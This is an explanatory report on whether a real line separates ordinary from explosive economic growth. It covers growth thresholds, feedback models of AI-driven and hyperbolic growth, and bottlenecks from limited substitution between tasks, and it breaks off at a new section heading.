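# Ordinary economic growth and extreme growth: whether a line divides them, and whether faster growth is desirable

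## Growth rates and the definitions of extreme growth

Economic growth is the increase over time in the quantity of goods and services an economy produces. In the richest countries, output per person has grown by about 2% a year for roughly 150 years. Several economists and AI researchers have asked whether advanced artificial intelligence could raise world economic growth to 30% a year or more, and in some of their models the growth rate itself rises every year. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, judged growth above 30% by 2100 plausible but far from certain. Whether such growth would differ from ordinary growth in more than amount depends first on what economists measure and where they draw the line between the two.

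### What grows

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value of the goods and services that a country produces in a year. It can rise merely because prices rise, so economists use real GDP, which removes the effect of price changes. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis describes this adjustment in its glossary under *quantity estimates*. The growth rate of real GDP is in effect an average of the growth rates in the quantity of each good and service, weighted by its share of spending. Suppose people spend 90% of their money on haircuts and 10% on computers. If the number of haircuts rises by 1% in a year and the number of computers by 30%, real GDP rises by 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%.

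Gross world product (GWP) is the sum of all countries' real GDP. Davidson, in a plain-language post for Open Philanthropy, notes that it also equals the number of people times their average income, so it can double if either population or average income doubles. World growth is somewhat higher than the rich countries' 2% because it includes population growth and the faster growth of poorer countries catching up. The International Monetary Fund expects world growth of 3.1% in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

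Growth models explain output by a few inputs. Labour is the work people do. Capital is the stock of machines, buildings and equipment that earlier output paid for. Any rise in output that these two cannot account for goes under the heading of total factor productivity (TFP), the usual stand-in for technology, though the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) rightly calls it a residual that lumps new ideas together with better institutions and much else. The standard formula is

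$$Y = A K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}$$

where Y is output, A is TFP, K is capital, L is labour, and α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, roughly a third. It follows that output grows at the rate of TFP, plus α times the growth of capital, plus 1 − α times the growth of labour. With TFP and labour each growing at 1% and capital at 3%, output grows at about 2.7%.

### Rates and doublings

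Growth compounds because each year's percentage increase applies to a larger total than the last. At a constant yearly rate g, output doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Output after ten years (start = 1) | Years at 2% for the same rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.2 | 10 |
| 3% | 23 | 1.3 | 15 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 2.6 | 48 |
| 15% | 5.0 | 4.0 | 71 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 6.2 | 92 |
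| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 | 132 |

Even ordinary growth leads to an unrecognisable world if it goes on long enough. An economy growing at 30% a year multiplies its output by about 14 in ten years, and one growing at 2% does the same in about 132 years. The Foundation for American Innovation quotes the historian Ian Morris, who says that another century of the familiar 3.5% growth would make the world economy some thirty times larger, and that the kinds of resources now in use could not support an economy of that size.

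Growth of 30% a year would leave much less time for each economic change. Davidson gives the example of electrification, which took British and American factories and homes from 1880 to 1950. At ten times the speed, it would have taken seven years. The economist Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, compares future growth with past growth in income. Income per person in the United States is now about 100 times the level below which people starve, a gain that took all of human history. Twenty-five years at 30% would multiply income by roughly another 700 (Jones rounds it to 1,000). Because the same growth can look more dramatic as a doubling time than as a percentage, some writers prefer doubling times. One is the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who based a test for the speed of AI's arrival on them.

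### Three shapes of curve

Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential, whether the rate is 2% or 200%. Growth is superexponential when the rate keeps rising, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. David Roodman, who fitted a superexponential curve to long-run world output, warned in a post for Open Philanthropy that hurried readers mistake superexponential growth for exponential growth.

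One equation covers most of the cases. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it for the capability of AI systems, but it serves for any quantity A:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{r}$$

The left side is the amount that A gains per unit of time. When r is 1, the gain is proportional to A and growth is exponential. When r is between 0 and 1, A still grows, but its percentage growth rate falls. When r is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, which means that it is superexponential and A would reach infinity at a finite date. If r is 2 and growth starts at 3% a year, the growth rate is proportional to output, so it reaches 6% once output has doubled and 12% once it has doubled again. The first doubling takes 16.7 years, the next 8.3 and the next 4.2, and the infinite series of doublings adds up to 33.3 years. The growth rate passes 30% in year 30, a little over three years before output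 would become infinite.

Ord also shows that a curve can be superexponential without being hyperbolic. If the gain is A log A, the growth rate itself grows at a constant percentage rate. A growth rate that starts at 3% and doubles every twenty years reaches 30% after about 66 years and keeps rising, yet output is finite at every date. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines an "intelligence explosion" (AI progress that feeds on itself) in two ways, as a sustained rise in the growth rate and as reaching infinity in finite time. The same condition produces both in its model because the model uses a power of A, as the equation above does. With other equations, such as A log A, the growth rate can keep rising without output reaching infinity in finite time.

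Ord doubts that anyone working on hyperbolic growth models expects the real quantity to become infinite. The usual view is that a hyperbola may describe part of a path well, just as an exponential describes the early part of an S-shaped curve, but that something left out of the model takes over before the curve reaches infinity. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recalls that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population and found that it went to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. When the 2026 paper appeared that October, a month before the predicted date, the population should have grown twelvefold over the preceding eleven months according to the curve, but it had grown nowhere near that much. This refutes the extrapolation but leaves open how well the curve described the earlier centuries.

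### The published thresholds

The oldest definition in this debate sets no numerical threshold. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, described the AI it was concerned with as "transformative", meaning that it would bring on a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. The organisation used the term to define what it would fund, but the term did not convey the intended scale very well. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser reported that most people who encountered it imagined something much smaller, perhaps because of talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". To show the scale intended, he charted six measures of human well-being and power over recorded history. On those measures, the change that followed the first Industrial Revolution is far larger than the changes caused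 by the Black Death and both world wars.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, expressed the comparison as a growth rate in a draft forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. World growth had risen tenfold, from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% after 1850. The same increase from today's 2–3% would give 20–30%, so Cotra defined transformative AI as software that would bring world growth into that range if people used it wherever it was profitable.

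Cotra had put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about 80%. Davidson, a colleague, checked whether economics gave good grounds to expect 3% growth for the rest of the century, which would have made that forecast untenable. He defined explosive growth as GWP growth above 30% a year because that is ten times today's rate.

Two years later, *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviewed the arguments on both sides and tightened the definition. It calls growth explosive when GWP in some year exceeds 130% of its highest value in any earlier year. Comparing with the earlier maximum excludes recoveries. If a disaster cut world output from 100 to 60 and output rebounded to 90 the next year, that 50% growth would not count as explosive. The paper justifies the 30% threshold as a tenfold increase in growth and as consistent with Davidson. The figure has since become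 customary. For example, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) includes an "intelligence explosion" scenario in which world growth rises from its 2.07% trend to 15% in 2027 and 30% from 2028.

Other writers have proposed different thresholds. In the discussion below Harris's *Summary* (2024), a digest of a paper sceptical of runaway AI progress, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested a tenfold rise in output within a decade, or 26% growth a year. He chose it to seem modest to people who expect a singularity and extreme to everyone else. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal set a far lower threshold in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, where they wanted a definition that economists could organise research around. As Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports it, AI is transformative if it raises TFP growth to at least three to five times its historical rate.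 If that rate were 1% a year, the threshold would be 3–5% for TFP growth and, once capital had caught up, about 4.5–7.5% for growth in output per worker. An economy could meet this definition while growing at a quarter of the rate that Erdil and Besiroglu require.

None of this explains why the line should fall at 30% rather than 15%. The 30% figure traces back through Davidson and Cotra to the tenfold rise in growth during the Industrial Revolution, and that factor depends heavily on a poorly known starting rate. If growth before 1700 was 0.2%, the same reasoning gives 10–15%. Jones objected to using the factor as evidence because it becomes enormous if early growth was 0.03% and infinite if it was zero, while the solid historical fact is that growth rose by about three percentage points. Davidson conceded some of this, but replied that one could count only growth rates that societies had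 sustained through several doublings of output, and that an economist in 1600 who used the objection to dismiss 3% growth would have been wrong. His reply is a fair defence of keeping an open mind about 30% growth, but it doesn't justify drawing the line there.

Expert opinion does not require so high a threshold either. In the survey that Davidson consulted, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth of GDP per person would average below 5% a year to 2100. Sustained growth of 15% would have astonished them about as much as growth at the threshold. The threshold is best read as a convention, a round number high enough that no ordinary boom could reach it.

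### Accelerated, accelerating and explosive

A threshold for extreme growth specifies a growth rate, but not whether that rate is still rising. The philosopher David Thorstad insisted on this distinction in the same discussion below Harris's *Summary*. Jaime Sevilla, an AI forecaster, had argued that even under weakened assumptions AI could bring growth up to ten times that of today's frontier economies, and had mentioned China's growth of 10% a year or more in the 2000s. Thorstad answered that growth is accelerated if it has jumped to a higher rate and accelerating if its rate keeps rising, and that only accelerating growth bears on the idea of a singularity. Steady growth at 10% a year is exponential, but it is not accelerating in this sense. The two terms are easy to confuse, and Thorstad himself had defined the hypothesis as a claim about "accelerated growth" in his published paper, *Against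 the singularity hypothesis*.

The distinction between fast growth and accelerating growth matters because a mechanism can produce one without the other. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) defines transformative AI without reference to a growth rate, as AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. In one of the paper's cases, machines can do all the work but production still needs land, which is in fixed supply and earns 5% of income. Long-run output growth then equals TFP growth divided by 1 minus capital's share of income. Before automation that share is 33%, so TFP growth of 1% gives output growth of 1.5%. Afterwards the share is 95%, and the same TFP growth gives output growth of 20%. Growth is more than ten times faster but stays constant, so output grows exponentially. Growth can also accelerate while remaining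 slow. On Davidson's figures, world growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, which no one alive at the time could have noticed.

"Explosive" can describe either the speed of growth or the shape of its curve. Davidson (2021) uses it for a speed. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, use it for a shape. In their paper, growth becomes explosive when feedback overcomes the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, and a simulation ends in a singularity within six years. John Fernald and Charles Jones also meant a shape when they wrote in 2014 that growth rates "could explode", with incomes becoming infinite in finite time, a line quoted in Pethokoukis (2023), *Could AI really generate explosive economic growth?*. Erdil and Besiroglu define the word as a speed, but then derive a hyperbolic curve and treat it as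 a prediction of explosive growth. Growth on a hyperbolic curve does eventually pass 30%, but the real economy will reach that rate only if the equation still holds by then.

From here on, this report uses "explosive growth" only for speed, meaning GWP growth of about 30% a year, and refers to the shapes of growth by their own names. Two questions remain. The first is whether something in how an economy works separates ordinary from extreme growth, or whether the line is arbitrary. The second is whether the answer matters for judging if faster growth is good.

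## Feedback: the mathematical line between steady and runaway growth

Steady and runaway growth differ in how the growth rate responds to the size of the economy. Let y be output as a multiple of today's, so that y is now 1, and write the growth rate as

$$g = s\,y^{B}$$

Here s is today's growth rate, and the exponent B measures the feedback from size to growth. If B is 0.5, an economy four times as large has twice the growth rate. If B is zero, size doesn't affect the growth rate, so growth is exponential. This is Ord's power law with output in place of AI capability and r equal to 1 + B.

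The path of the growth rate follows in two steps. When output grows at rate g, y to the power B grows at rate Bg, so the growth rate itself rises by Bg² a year. Dividing by g² shows that 1/g falls by the same amount, B, every year. If growth starts at g₀, then

$$g(t) = \frac{g_0}{1 - B\,g_0\,t}$$

When B is positive, the denominator shrinks to zero after 1/(Bg₀) years, and output becomes infinite on that date. This is hyperbolic growth. When B is negative, the denominator keeps getting larger and growth slows down without ever stopping. For an economy that starts at 3% a year, the formula gives these paths:

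| B | Growth after 50 years | Years until growth is 30% | Output by then (today = 1) | Years until output is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.7% | never | – | never |
| 0 | 3.0% | never | – | never |
| 0.05 | 3.2% | 600 | 10²⁰ | 667 |
| 0.24 | 4.7% | 125 | 15,000 | 139 |
| 0.55 | 17% | 55 | 66 | 61 |

With B at 0.55, about the value Roodman got from long-run world output, growth reaches 30% in about 55 years. With B at 0.05, it rises to only 3.2% after 50 years, a change that national statisticians would struggle to detect. Both curves are hyperbolic, but the second would have to hold while output grew by a factor of a hundred billion billion before growth became explosive, and something would surely interrupt it first.

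The time until the singularity, when the model's output becomes infinite, depends only on the product of the starting growth rate and the exponent B, so the two matter equally. Kendiukhov (2020) solved the same equation for AI in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*. In the paper's example, human engineers improve AI at the historical pace of computer processors, which doubled in performance every 18 months, until AI matches the engineers and takes over its own design. From then on, B is 1 and the starting rate is 46% a year, so the singularity comes 2.2 years later. In the earlier example, which had the same exponent but a starting rate of 3%, it took 33 years.

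### Which inputs grow with output

B is positive or negative depending on what an economy can buy more of. An accumulable input is one that higher output can be used to produce more of. Machines are accumulable and land isn't. Suppose an economy spends a fixed fraction of its output on accumulable inputs, in fixed proportions, and call their total quantity Z. Suppose also that doubling Z multiplies output by 2 to the power c. Then Z grows at a rate proportional to Y/Z, where Y is output, and since Z is proportional to Y to the power 1/c, the growth rate is proportional to Y to the power 1 − 1/c. So

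$$B = 1 - \frac{1}{c}$$

Growth is runaway when c, the returns to accumulable inputs, is above 1. When c equals 1, doubling the inputs doubles output, and growth is exponential.

In a modern economy capital has an exponent of about a third, so doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only 26%. With c at a third, B is −2, and growth from machines alone soon dies away. Research helps because ideas are non-rival, meaning that any number of factories can use the same design at once. If an economy doubles its machines and its workers, output already doubles, and any improvement in the designs comes on top. But ideas also get harder to find. The usual way to write this is

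$$g_A \propto A^{-\beta} R$$

where A is technology, g_A its growth rate, R the research effort and β the diminishing returns to research. To keep technology growing steadily, research effort has to grow β times as fast as technology does. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that, for the US economy as a whole, β is about 3.1. Research that output could pay for would therefore add 1/3.1, or 0.32, to c. That makes 0.65 in all, which is still short of 1.

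Labour is missing from this feedback loop. In the pre-industrial past, more output fed more people, who then worked and had ideas, so labour grew with output. It no longer does, because richer countries do not have more children. Trammell and Korinek show that, as a result, technology in the standard model grows in the long run at the rate of population growth divided by β (with a correction for researchers duplicating one another's work). On this account, growth has been steady because the number of researchers kept rising for reasons largely unrelated to output, and growth will fade if that number stops rising.

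Automation would make it possible to accumulate labour again, since an economy could build AI workers out of its own output. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if machines can do all the work, the exponents on machines and labour together come to 1 and research adds 0.32, so c is 1.32. Up to 32% of production could depend on land and other things that nobody can make more of, and c would still not fall below 1. They describe output as growing in proportion to Y to the power c, but that exponent applies to the inputs. The feedback for output is weaker, with B at 0.24. Both versions put the dividing line at c = 1, but they give different speeds. With B at 0.24, an economy that started out growing at 3% a year would take 125 years to reach 30%.

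But it would not have to start at 3%, because full automation would change s as well as B, and the change in s could matter more.

### Robots that build robots

Trammell and Korinek model an economy in which technology stands still and machines can do everything a person can. Its output is the sum of what the machines produce and what the people produce. As machines accumulate, the human part becomes negligible, and the growth rate becomes the saving rate times machines' yearly output as a share of their value, minus the rate at which they wear out. If machines produce 70% of their value each year, the economy saves half its output, and 5% of machines wear out each year, the economy grows at 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.05 = 30% a year. It keeps growing at that rate for as long as it has materials and energy. B is zero, so growth is exponential, as it is today.

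Erdil and Besiroglu put prices on a similar model. They let investment buy both ordinary capital and AI workers, hold technology constant, and find that output grows faster than 30% a year in the long run if an AI worker costs less than

$$\$150{,}000 \times (\text{saving rate})^{10/7}$$

The cost estimate of about $15,000 per AI worker uses the hardware prices of the time and assumes that the human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that cost, a saving rate of 20% is enough, and many Western countries have saved that much. Growth is only slightly slower if the AI workers arrive long after the money is spent.

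The result depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computation. If an AI worker needed ten times as much computation, it would cost $150,000, and the economy would have to save its entire output to grow at 30%. Kendiukhov quotes estimates for the brain that range from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ operations per second. The model also leaves out falling hardware prices, which would make AI workers cheaper. It does show that explosive growth can happen without better technology or feedback from size to growth, as long as a copy of a worker is cheap enough.

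If the machines also improve, the growth rate rises. If output per machine in the example above rises by just 1% a year, growth climbs from about 30% to about 65% over 70 years and keeps climbing. This growth follows the shape of Ord's A log A curve, so output never becomes infinite. When land is included, growth returns to a constant rate, as in Trammell and Korinek's case of steady 20% growth.

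Trammell and Korinek add that this regime doesn't depend on a breakthrough in AI. Suppose someone could build a machine able to do all human work, but at an extremely high price. As long as ordinary technical progress keeps raising wages, the machine will one day be cheaper than a person, and from then on the economy can expand its workforce by building more machines. This conclusion depends on wages continuing to rise and on such a machine being possible, and we can't infer from it when the change would happen.

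### Two kinds of growth explosion

In a 2019 chapter, Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguished two kinds of growth explosion that writers on the singularity often conflate. In Type I, the growth rate rises without limit but stays finite at every moment. In Type II, output becomes infinite at a finite date. The improving robots produce a Type I explosion, and any constant positive B produces a Type II explosion.

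Aghion and colleagues work through four routes. In the first, goods production is automated while technology advances at a steady pace, which gives Type I for the reason just described. In the second, machines take over research instead. More ideas raise output, which pays for more machines, which find more ideas. This gives Type II, but only if β is below 1, and Aghion and colleagues concede that the evidence on innovation mostly suggests it is not. AI might remove one cause of diminishing returns, the years people need to learn what is already known. But if good ideas are running out, AI could not replenish them, just as a better fisherman "would not change what is in the pond".

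The third route does not require complete automation. Aghion and colleagues assume that plentiful machine work can make up for scarce human work, so that income shares stay fixed however many machines there are. In Trammell and Korinek's simplest statement of the condition, growth is hyperbolic when capital's share in research, divided by labour's share in production, exceeds β. If half of the tasks in each are automated and β is 0.5, the ratio is 1, well above β, so growth is hyperbolic. If β is 3.1 and automation is equal in both, machines would have to do 76% of the tasks. The published proof of this case has a mistake in its last step. Charles Jones's annotated copy marks the mistake, credits Philip Trammell with a correct proof, and links to another by the AI model ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

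The fourth case is superintelligence, in which an AI improves its own intelligence until its cognitive powers are unbounded. Output also becomes unbounded only if physical tasks are inessential, a claim Aghion and colleagues think nobody would defend, or if the AI's intelligence also speeds up invention in physical tasks.

These results all change if some human task is essential, meaning no amount of machine work can replace it. Growth rates then cannot run away until every task is automated (see weak links). Essential tasks also explain how an economy can automate for two centuries without runaway growth. If firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, people concentrate in fewer and fewer tasks, and Aghion and colleagues find that growth settles at a higher but constant rate.

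With β at around 3, automating research alone looks much less dramatic. Trammell and Korinek calculate that it would raise the long-run growth rate of technology from a third of the population growth rate to a half, after an initial burst of faster growth. They estimate that the stock of Nvidia's AI chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if software were as efficient as the brain, roughly the number of people doing research worldwide. That stock had been doubling every ten months.

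There are also reasons to think β would be lower for AI than for people. Trammell and Korinek point out that a larger research budget could buy bigger minds as well as more of them, and that a lab could run copies of its best researcher, whereas expanding the human profession has meant hiring less able people. One estimate that allows for this puts β at about 1.7. However, some experiments must wait for the results of others, which would cap the speed of research no matter how many researchers there were. Firms may also lack the incentive to innovate, because an inventor profits only until the next invention comes along. If inventions came fast enough, no one would pay to develop them.

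### Adding up the loops

The average β for the whole economy hides large differences between industries. In semiconductors, one of the industries that make AI, performance has grown about five times as fast as the research workforce, which implies a β of 0.2. Davidson and colleagues therefore split research into sectors and asked when the combined feedback among them overcomes diminishing returns.

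The simplest version has software research alone. The amount of AI labour is the number of computers times the efficiency of the software that runs on them, so better software means more AI researchers, who write better software. Ord sets out the algebra: with computers fixed and no duplication of effort, the growth rate of software efficiency is proportional to that efficiency to the power 1 − β. Growth is hyperbolic if β is below 1. A second version adds hardware research, which also increases AI labour by making each chip faster. A third adds the rest of the economy, which pays for the chips. The full condition for hyperbolic growth is

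$$f_Y + \frac{f_S}{\beta_S} + \frac{f_H}{\beta_H} + \frac{f_A}{(1-\alpha)\,\beta_A} > 1$$

Each f is an automation share, the fraction of human tasks that AI has taken over in a sector. The sectors are the production of goods and services (Y), software research (S), hardware research (H) and research on all other technology (A). Labour's share of income is 1 − α.

The left side of the condition is the percentage by which AI labour rises after an initial 1% increase in it has gone once around the feedback loop. If AI does a fraction f_S of the work in software research, the initial increase raises effective research effort there by f_S per cent. Each 1% of progress takes β_S per cent more effort, so software ends up f_S/β_S per cent better. Hardware works the same way. In goods production, the initial increase raises output by f_Y per cent once capital has caught up. General research adds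 the last term, which includes a division by 1 − α because better technology raises output, which buys capital, which raises output again. Higher output buys proportionately more computers, which adds to AI labour. If the left side is more than 1, each trip around the feedback loop brings a larger gain than the last.

The calibration of Davidson and colleagues sets β at 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for everything else, with a labour share of 0.6. When AI does everything, the four terms are 1 for production, 1 for software, 5 for hardware and 0.54 for general research, or 7.54 in total. An equal share of automation in every sector therefore crosses the line at 1/7.54, or 13%. Other combinations work out as follows:

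| Where AI takes over tasks | Share needed to cross the line |
|---|---|
| All four sectors | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 20% |
| Goods production and general research | 65% |
| Software research only | 100% lands exactly on the line |
| Goods production only | 100% lands exactly on the line |
| General research only | 100% is not enough |

The rows are consistent with the older results. Full automation of goods production puts the economy exactly on the line, because robots that build robots grow exponentially, and any automation of research then pushes it into runaway growth. Trammell and Korinek reach the same conclusion in a different way. Leaving out chips and software raises the threshold from 13% to 65%, so the line seems so near because progress in computing is unusually easy.

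Most of this effect comes from hardware. Trammell and Korinek warn that the β estimate of 0.2 holds only if the chip industry gained nothing from advances in other industries, and it surely gained something from optics, chemistry and materials science. If the true β were 1, the threshold would rise to 28% for equal automation everywhere and to 50% for automation of software and hardware research together.

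Davidson and colleagues simulated a case in which AI does all of software research and 5% of the work in the other three sectors, with starting rates taken from recent trends in AI progress. The left side of the condition is then 1.33. The 5% in hardware contributes 0.25 to that total, about three quarters of the margin over 1. The model reaches a singularity within six years.

The wait is this short because the starting growth rate is so high. To reach infinity in six years, the product of B and g₀ has to be one sixth. An economy growing at 3% would need a B of 5.6, far above any value considered so far. But the efficiency of AI software has roughly tripled each year, a continuous growth rate of 110%, and at that rate a B of 0.15 is enough. The six-year figure therefore depends on software still improving at its recent pace when people leave the research, and on the feedback loop through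 chip factories and the wider economy keeping up. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough, so the pace of automation is another assumption to check.

Five months later, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, rebuilt the argument so that data from AI companies could test it. They use elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%. They measure the strength of each feedback loop by multiplying the elasticities along it, then add up the loops. If a 1% rise in the efficiency of AI algorithms raises the yearly improvement in that efficiency by more than 1%, progress accelerates without any outside help. At exactly 1%, progress is exponential, and below 1%, the growth rate falls toward zero. The total elasticity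 is the same quantity as 1 + B.

They calibrated the model using only the central loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI does more research. They left out the loops through the wider economy because those are slower. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so the return to research is about 1, which matches the software β of Davidson and colleagues. They measured capability with an index from the research group Epoch AI and found that progress sustains itself if one more point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

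Cunningham and colleagues had to improvise an estimate of the feedback from a survey of Anthropic's staff. Engineers there reported that Claude models made them about four times as productive after a gain of 16 points, or 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues consider that an overestimate. Taken at face value, it implies that each 1% gain in algorithms leads to a further gain of a little under 0.6%. That is too little for the loop to sustain itself, though they think the loop is getting stronger, and an estimate based on a staff survey could easily be wrong by enough to change the conclusion.

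The two papers are compatible because Davidson and colleagues ask how much automation it would take to cross the line, while Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the loop is now. But the later paper adds two cautions that a single exponent doesn't capture. First, the acceleration could be narrow, because AI might get better and better at improving its own algorithms but no better at most of the work that makes up GDP. Second, elasticities change. Suppose that training an AI takes two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one. Even if that process became free, total efficiency would only double, so the data would show a self-sustaining acceleration for a while before it stopped.

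### Hanson's line between patience and wealth

In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) drew the line somewhere else. He asked what limits investment and found two modes of growth.

In the slow mode, people's patience limits growth. Investors want a return of about 3% a year for waiting, and a further return because they expect to be richer later and will value money less. With incomes growing at 2%, they require about 5%. A technology that makes some projects extremely profitable hardly changes this, because investors race to be first. They enter a promising field as soon as it offers a normal return, and the effort of getting in ahead of the others uses up the excess. Hanson's example is the contest among software companies to own the dominant operating system. Growth depends on the return on the worst project that anyone still finds worth funding,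 and a technology has to improve nearly every kind of capital to raise that return.

In the fast mode, there are so many good projects that investors would put in more than the world has. Investment then depends on the world's wealth, not on investors' patience. Growth rises steeply from one mode to the other. Hanson assumes that investors capture half of the total return on their projects, and that in 1995 the world devoted 34% of its capital to making more capital. By his equations, raising that share to 48% would let incomes grow at 30% a year instead of 2%. But the worst project would have to return 66% a year in total, up from 10%.

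He inferred from past growth rates that the world was 13% of the way to the fast mode in 1750 and 68% of the way in 1995. If that trend continued, the world would reach the fast mode around 2150. The inference is fragile. He called the 1750 growth figure very crude and the one-half assumption somewhat arbitrary, and he derived the saving shares from the same growth rates they are meant to explain.

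Hanson's line separates slow growth from fast growth, while the exponent B determines whether growth accelerates. An economy in Hanson's fast mode might therefore grow at a high constant rate or at a rising one, depending on what technology offers. Trammell and Korinek considered whether people in a booming economy might save so little that growth stopped accelerating. This would require people to become steadily less willing to postpone consumption as they grow richer, because the rising return on capital makes saving ever more rewarding.

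### Shape and speed

The mathematics therefore contains a real line at c = 1, where the economy changes from one whose growth runs down without outside help to one whose growth feeds itself. The line's position doesn't depend on the choice of units or threshold, but the line does depend on the growth equation being a power law. Power laws skip over the narrow zone where Ord's A log A curve lies, and that zone matters because improving robots fall in it.

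Ord also shows that strong feedback produces a singularity only if the time each loop takes shrinks towards zero. Ord calls this the generation time; it might be the time needed to train the next model or build the next chip factory. If it stays fixed, output cannot become infinite at a finite date, however large the gain from each round. On the path with B at 0.55, growth passes 100% a year in year 59, and all faster growth occurs in the less than two years that follow. New factories, power stations and mines would have to appear within weeks, then days. Growth would stop resembling a hyperbola before that, because each loop would take too long.

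The line is a poor guide to how fast an economy grows, which is mostly what matters in practice. An economy with B at 0.05 is past the line, but it will look ordinary for longer than anyone now alive will live. Self-copying machines can sustain steady growth of 30% a year with B at zero. Even an economy below the line can be transformed. Suppose that automation immediately raised growth to 30% a year but left B at −0.1, so that growth then began to fade. After twenty years, growth would be down to 19% a year, and output would be 110 times its starting level.

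## Bottlenecks: why crossing the line may be slow

An economy on the runaway side of the line can still take decades to speed up, because the feedback depends on work that machines can't yet do. How much that work holds back everything else depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one task can replace another. When one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, businesses use about σ% more of it relative to the other. The cheaper task's share of their spending therefore rises if σ is above 1 and falls if σ is below 1.

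Suppose a clinic has two tasks, reading scans and treating patients, which start out equally important. A standard formula for its output is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} X_1^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2} X_2^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where X₁ is the quantity of scan reading, X₂ is the quantity of treatment, and both equal 1 today. If σ is 0.5, this simplifies to 2/(1/X₁ + 1/X₂). Software that reads ten times as many scans then raises the clinic's output from 1 to 1.82. A hundred times as many scans raises it to 1.98, and no number of scans can raise it above 2. If σ is 0.3, the ceiling is 1.35. But if σ is 1, output is the square root of X₁ times X₂, so a hundred times as many scans raises output to 10, and there is no ceiling.

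When σ is below 1, treatment is a weak link in the clinic's work. The idea comes from Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) recounts that the model is named after the rubber seals that turned brittle in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Aghion and colleagues applied the idea to growth in their 2019 chapter, suggesting that whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve" may limit it.

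### What unlimited software would be worth

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist and co-author of the 2019 chapter, applies this to software in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Software is about 2% of US GDP, and he calculates that an infinite amount of it would make the economy only about 2% richer. (Benjamin Jones, who commented on Davidson's report, also co-authored the 2019 chapter.)

The general formula appears in a paper he wrote with his colleague Christopher Tonetti. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, suppose that machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of spending, while everything else stays the same. In the clinic's formula, the term for scans then drops to zero, because its exponent is negative, and the remaining term sets the level of output. Output is multiplied by

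$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

| σ | Gain from unlimited software (s = 2%) | Gain if s is a third | Gain if s is a half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 700% |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited | unlimited |

Jones's figure of 2% therefore assumes that σ is 0.5. If σ is 0.3, the value he and Tonetti prefer, unlimited software would add less than 1%. They also consider unlimited cognitive work, meaning any work a person could do remotely with a computer. If such work earns a third of all income, the gain is 19%. According to Conversable Economist, the published version of Jones's essay puts the share at half and also arrives at 19%. Those figures imply a σ of 0.2.

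Even the larger gains in the table would come only once. If the economy got 50% richer over a decade because machines took over all cognitive work, growth would be four or five percentage points higher for those ten years and would then fall back.

The calculation assumes that unlimited software would do only the tasks software does now, so it is a weak guide to AI, which is software that takes over work people do now. As AI spreads to more tasks, s rises, and so does the gain. How fast s rises matters more than how good AI becomes at any one task.

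The history of computers gives some evidence on σ, the other crucial number. Chips now hold about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If σ were above 1, falling prices should have raised the share of income that goes to computers. In the US private sector, that share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, but it has since fallen to 3.0%. Computers also took over new tasks in those years, which would have raised their share, so the fall is even stronger evidence that σ is below 1. Studies of how easily businesses replace workers with capital also find values below 1, mostly between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper limits because σ describes a fixed set of tasks, while businesses in those studies could also respond to higher wages by automating more tasks.

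### What automation has contributed since 1950

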